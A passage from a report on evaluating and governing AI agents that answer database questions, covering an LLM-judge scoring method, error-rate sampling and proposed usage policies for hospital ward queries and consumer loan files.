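*F* is 5 if the query applies every condition in the question, 4 if it also adds others, 3 if it applies only some and 0 if it applies none. *V* runs from 5 for "correct" to 0 for "incorrect". *B* adds back one point when the added conditions are known to be harmless. When the judging model is unsure, *C* reduces the score to 80% or 50% of its value. Arif and Singh suggest that scores of 90 or more need no action, scores below 75 need human review and scores below 50 need immediate review.

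The method could catch the haemoglobin error described at the start. The question was about the current stay, but the query selected only the patient, so *F* would be 3. If the judge rated the query "potentially incorrect", *V* would be 2 and the score at most 50, which would send the answer to a reviewer.

A query that doubles a customer's debt could still score 100, because it selects the right customer, adds up balances and averages income, as the question asked. The judge sees neither the schema nor the data and doesn't run the query, so it may miss that a customer can have several income records, which can make the query count the same balance twice. The method also lets an organisation exclude access-control conditions from the comparison, and a query that ignored a ward restriction would then lose no points.

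Arif and Singh report average scores of 82 to 91 for three unnamed agents, but these are not percentages of correct answers. They tuned the cut-offs for *C* against developers' judgments, but don't report how often the final score agreed with those judgments. They also warn that the method is less accurate on deeply nested queries. A hospital can use the scores to choose which answers to review first, but not to show that the agent's error rate is within the limit.

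Kensho watches for simpler warning signs, including empty results, unexpectedly large results, too many missing values and users who rephrase the same question. These checks would not reliably catch a wrong figure that looks plausible, such as a debt of 30,000.

To estimate how often delivered answers are wrong, the organisation needs experts to write reference queries for a random sample of them. At 25 answers a week, checking 300 takes 12 weeks, and if 2% of answers are wrong, a week's sample has only a 40% chance of containing an error. A fixed set of questions with stored reference queries, rerun every night, will reveal a sudden change sooner. Stanford similarly reruns its automations' tests when a supplier updates or retires a model, and periodically extracts some of the same patients' records again to detect changes in the data.

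### A policy for ward questions

A hospital could start with this policy for nurses who ask an agent about their patients:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted data | Test results, medicines and observations for patients now on the nurse's ward |
| Permitted actions | Find recorded values and show them with dates and links to the original record; no calculations, advice or changes |
| Required test result | At most 20 wrong answers to 300 past ward questions, and none with another patient's data |
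| Log | The nurse, the agent, the question, every query, the patient numbers and values returned, and the text shown |
| Approver | The chief nurse, after the data owner, privacy and security staff and independent clinical reviewers agree |
| Stopping condition | The duty manager switches it off after any disclosure of another patient's data; it returns to a small group after ten errors in 100 checked answers |

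The test result supports an error rate below 10%, which may be too loose. If nurses ask 200 questions a day and 5% of the answers are wrong, they will see ten wrong values a day. The policy relies on nurses to open the link before they act, and they are least likely to do so when the ward is busy. The link also doesn't help much if it leads to a genuine result from the wrong date. The hospital could require a stricter test for values that nurses act on immediately, such as potassium or blood sugar.

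The policy may also be too strict to be useful. Duke's registered nurses asked Scout to evaluate or work something out in 43% of their tasks, more often than any other group. These early volunteers may not be typical, but a tool that only looks up values would have refused much of what they wanted. A nurse preparing for a patient's transfer from another ward would get no answer either. Yeh and colleagues argue that restrictions on writing prompts drove staff to keep their prompts in personal documents, where nobody could monitor them.

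The hospital can fix the transfer problem by extending the row-level rule to patients with an accepted transfer. Given the wrong dose totals at Duke, it has less reason to relax the ban on calculations before testing them. After testing, it could permit calculations one at a time, each with its own approved query.

### A policy for loan files

For consumer loans, a bank could let an agent assemble the file but not assess the applicant:

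| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted data | The applicant's balances, income records and application; a credit report only if linked to that application; no individual transactions |
| Permitted actions | Run approved queries and draft the file with a source for each figure; no recommendation, decision or change to bank records |
| Required test result | The correct total debt for 3,000 randomly chosen customers, and 300 complete files with no error that could change a decision |
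| Log | The application number, the officer, the query and result behind each figure, the data as they stood, the file shown and the decision, kept for at least 25 months and until any dispute ends |
| Approver | The chief credit officer, after the data owner, privacy and security staff, compliance staff and independent testers agree |
| Stopping condition | The credit operations manager stops it after one wrong total in a live file or any data about another person; officers go back to assembling files by hand if they miss more than one in ten planted errors |

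Hsu and colleagues give a similar example of a loan agent that gathers credit and income data but pauses for approval before each change to the bank's systems. In their view, the approval button does not prove human control. If officers approve everything within seconds and never edit or reject a draft, the bank should classify the agent as working on its own. The policy therefore includes planted errors to check whether officers are reviewing the drafts.

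One objection is that the policy still expects too much of loan officers. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), 20 people who knew SQL answered 46% of questions correctly with a language model's help and 64% when they wrote the queries themselves. The help made them faster but not more accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most loan officers can't read SQL. Even after 300 clean files, up to 500 of the next 50,000 could be faulty. Refused applicants may not notice the faults, so the stopping condition might not be triggered. The bank would have to check a random sample of refusals to find them.

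Critics could also object that the policy is too strict because it would prohibit most of what DBS's agents do, such as reading reports and drafting assessments. Automating that work may save far more time than automating the copying of balances into a file. Looser limits are easier to defend for corporate loans than for consumer loans, because a corporate borrower has its own accountants and can contest a wrong figure, while a consumer never sees the file.

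The policy also holds the agent to a standard that the bank's own staff may not meet. The bank can check this by having officers assemble the same 300 files by hand. If they make more serious errors than the agent, rejecting the agent over a single error leaves applicants worse off.
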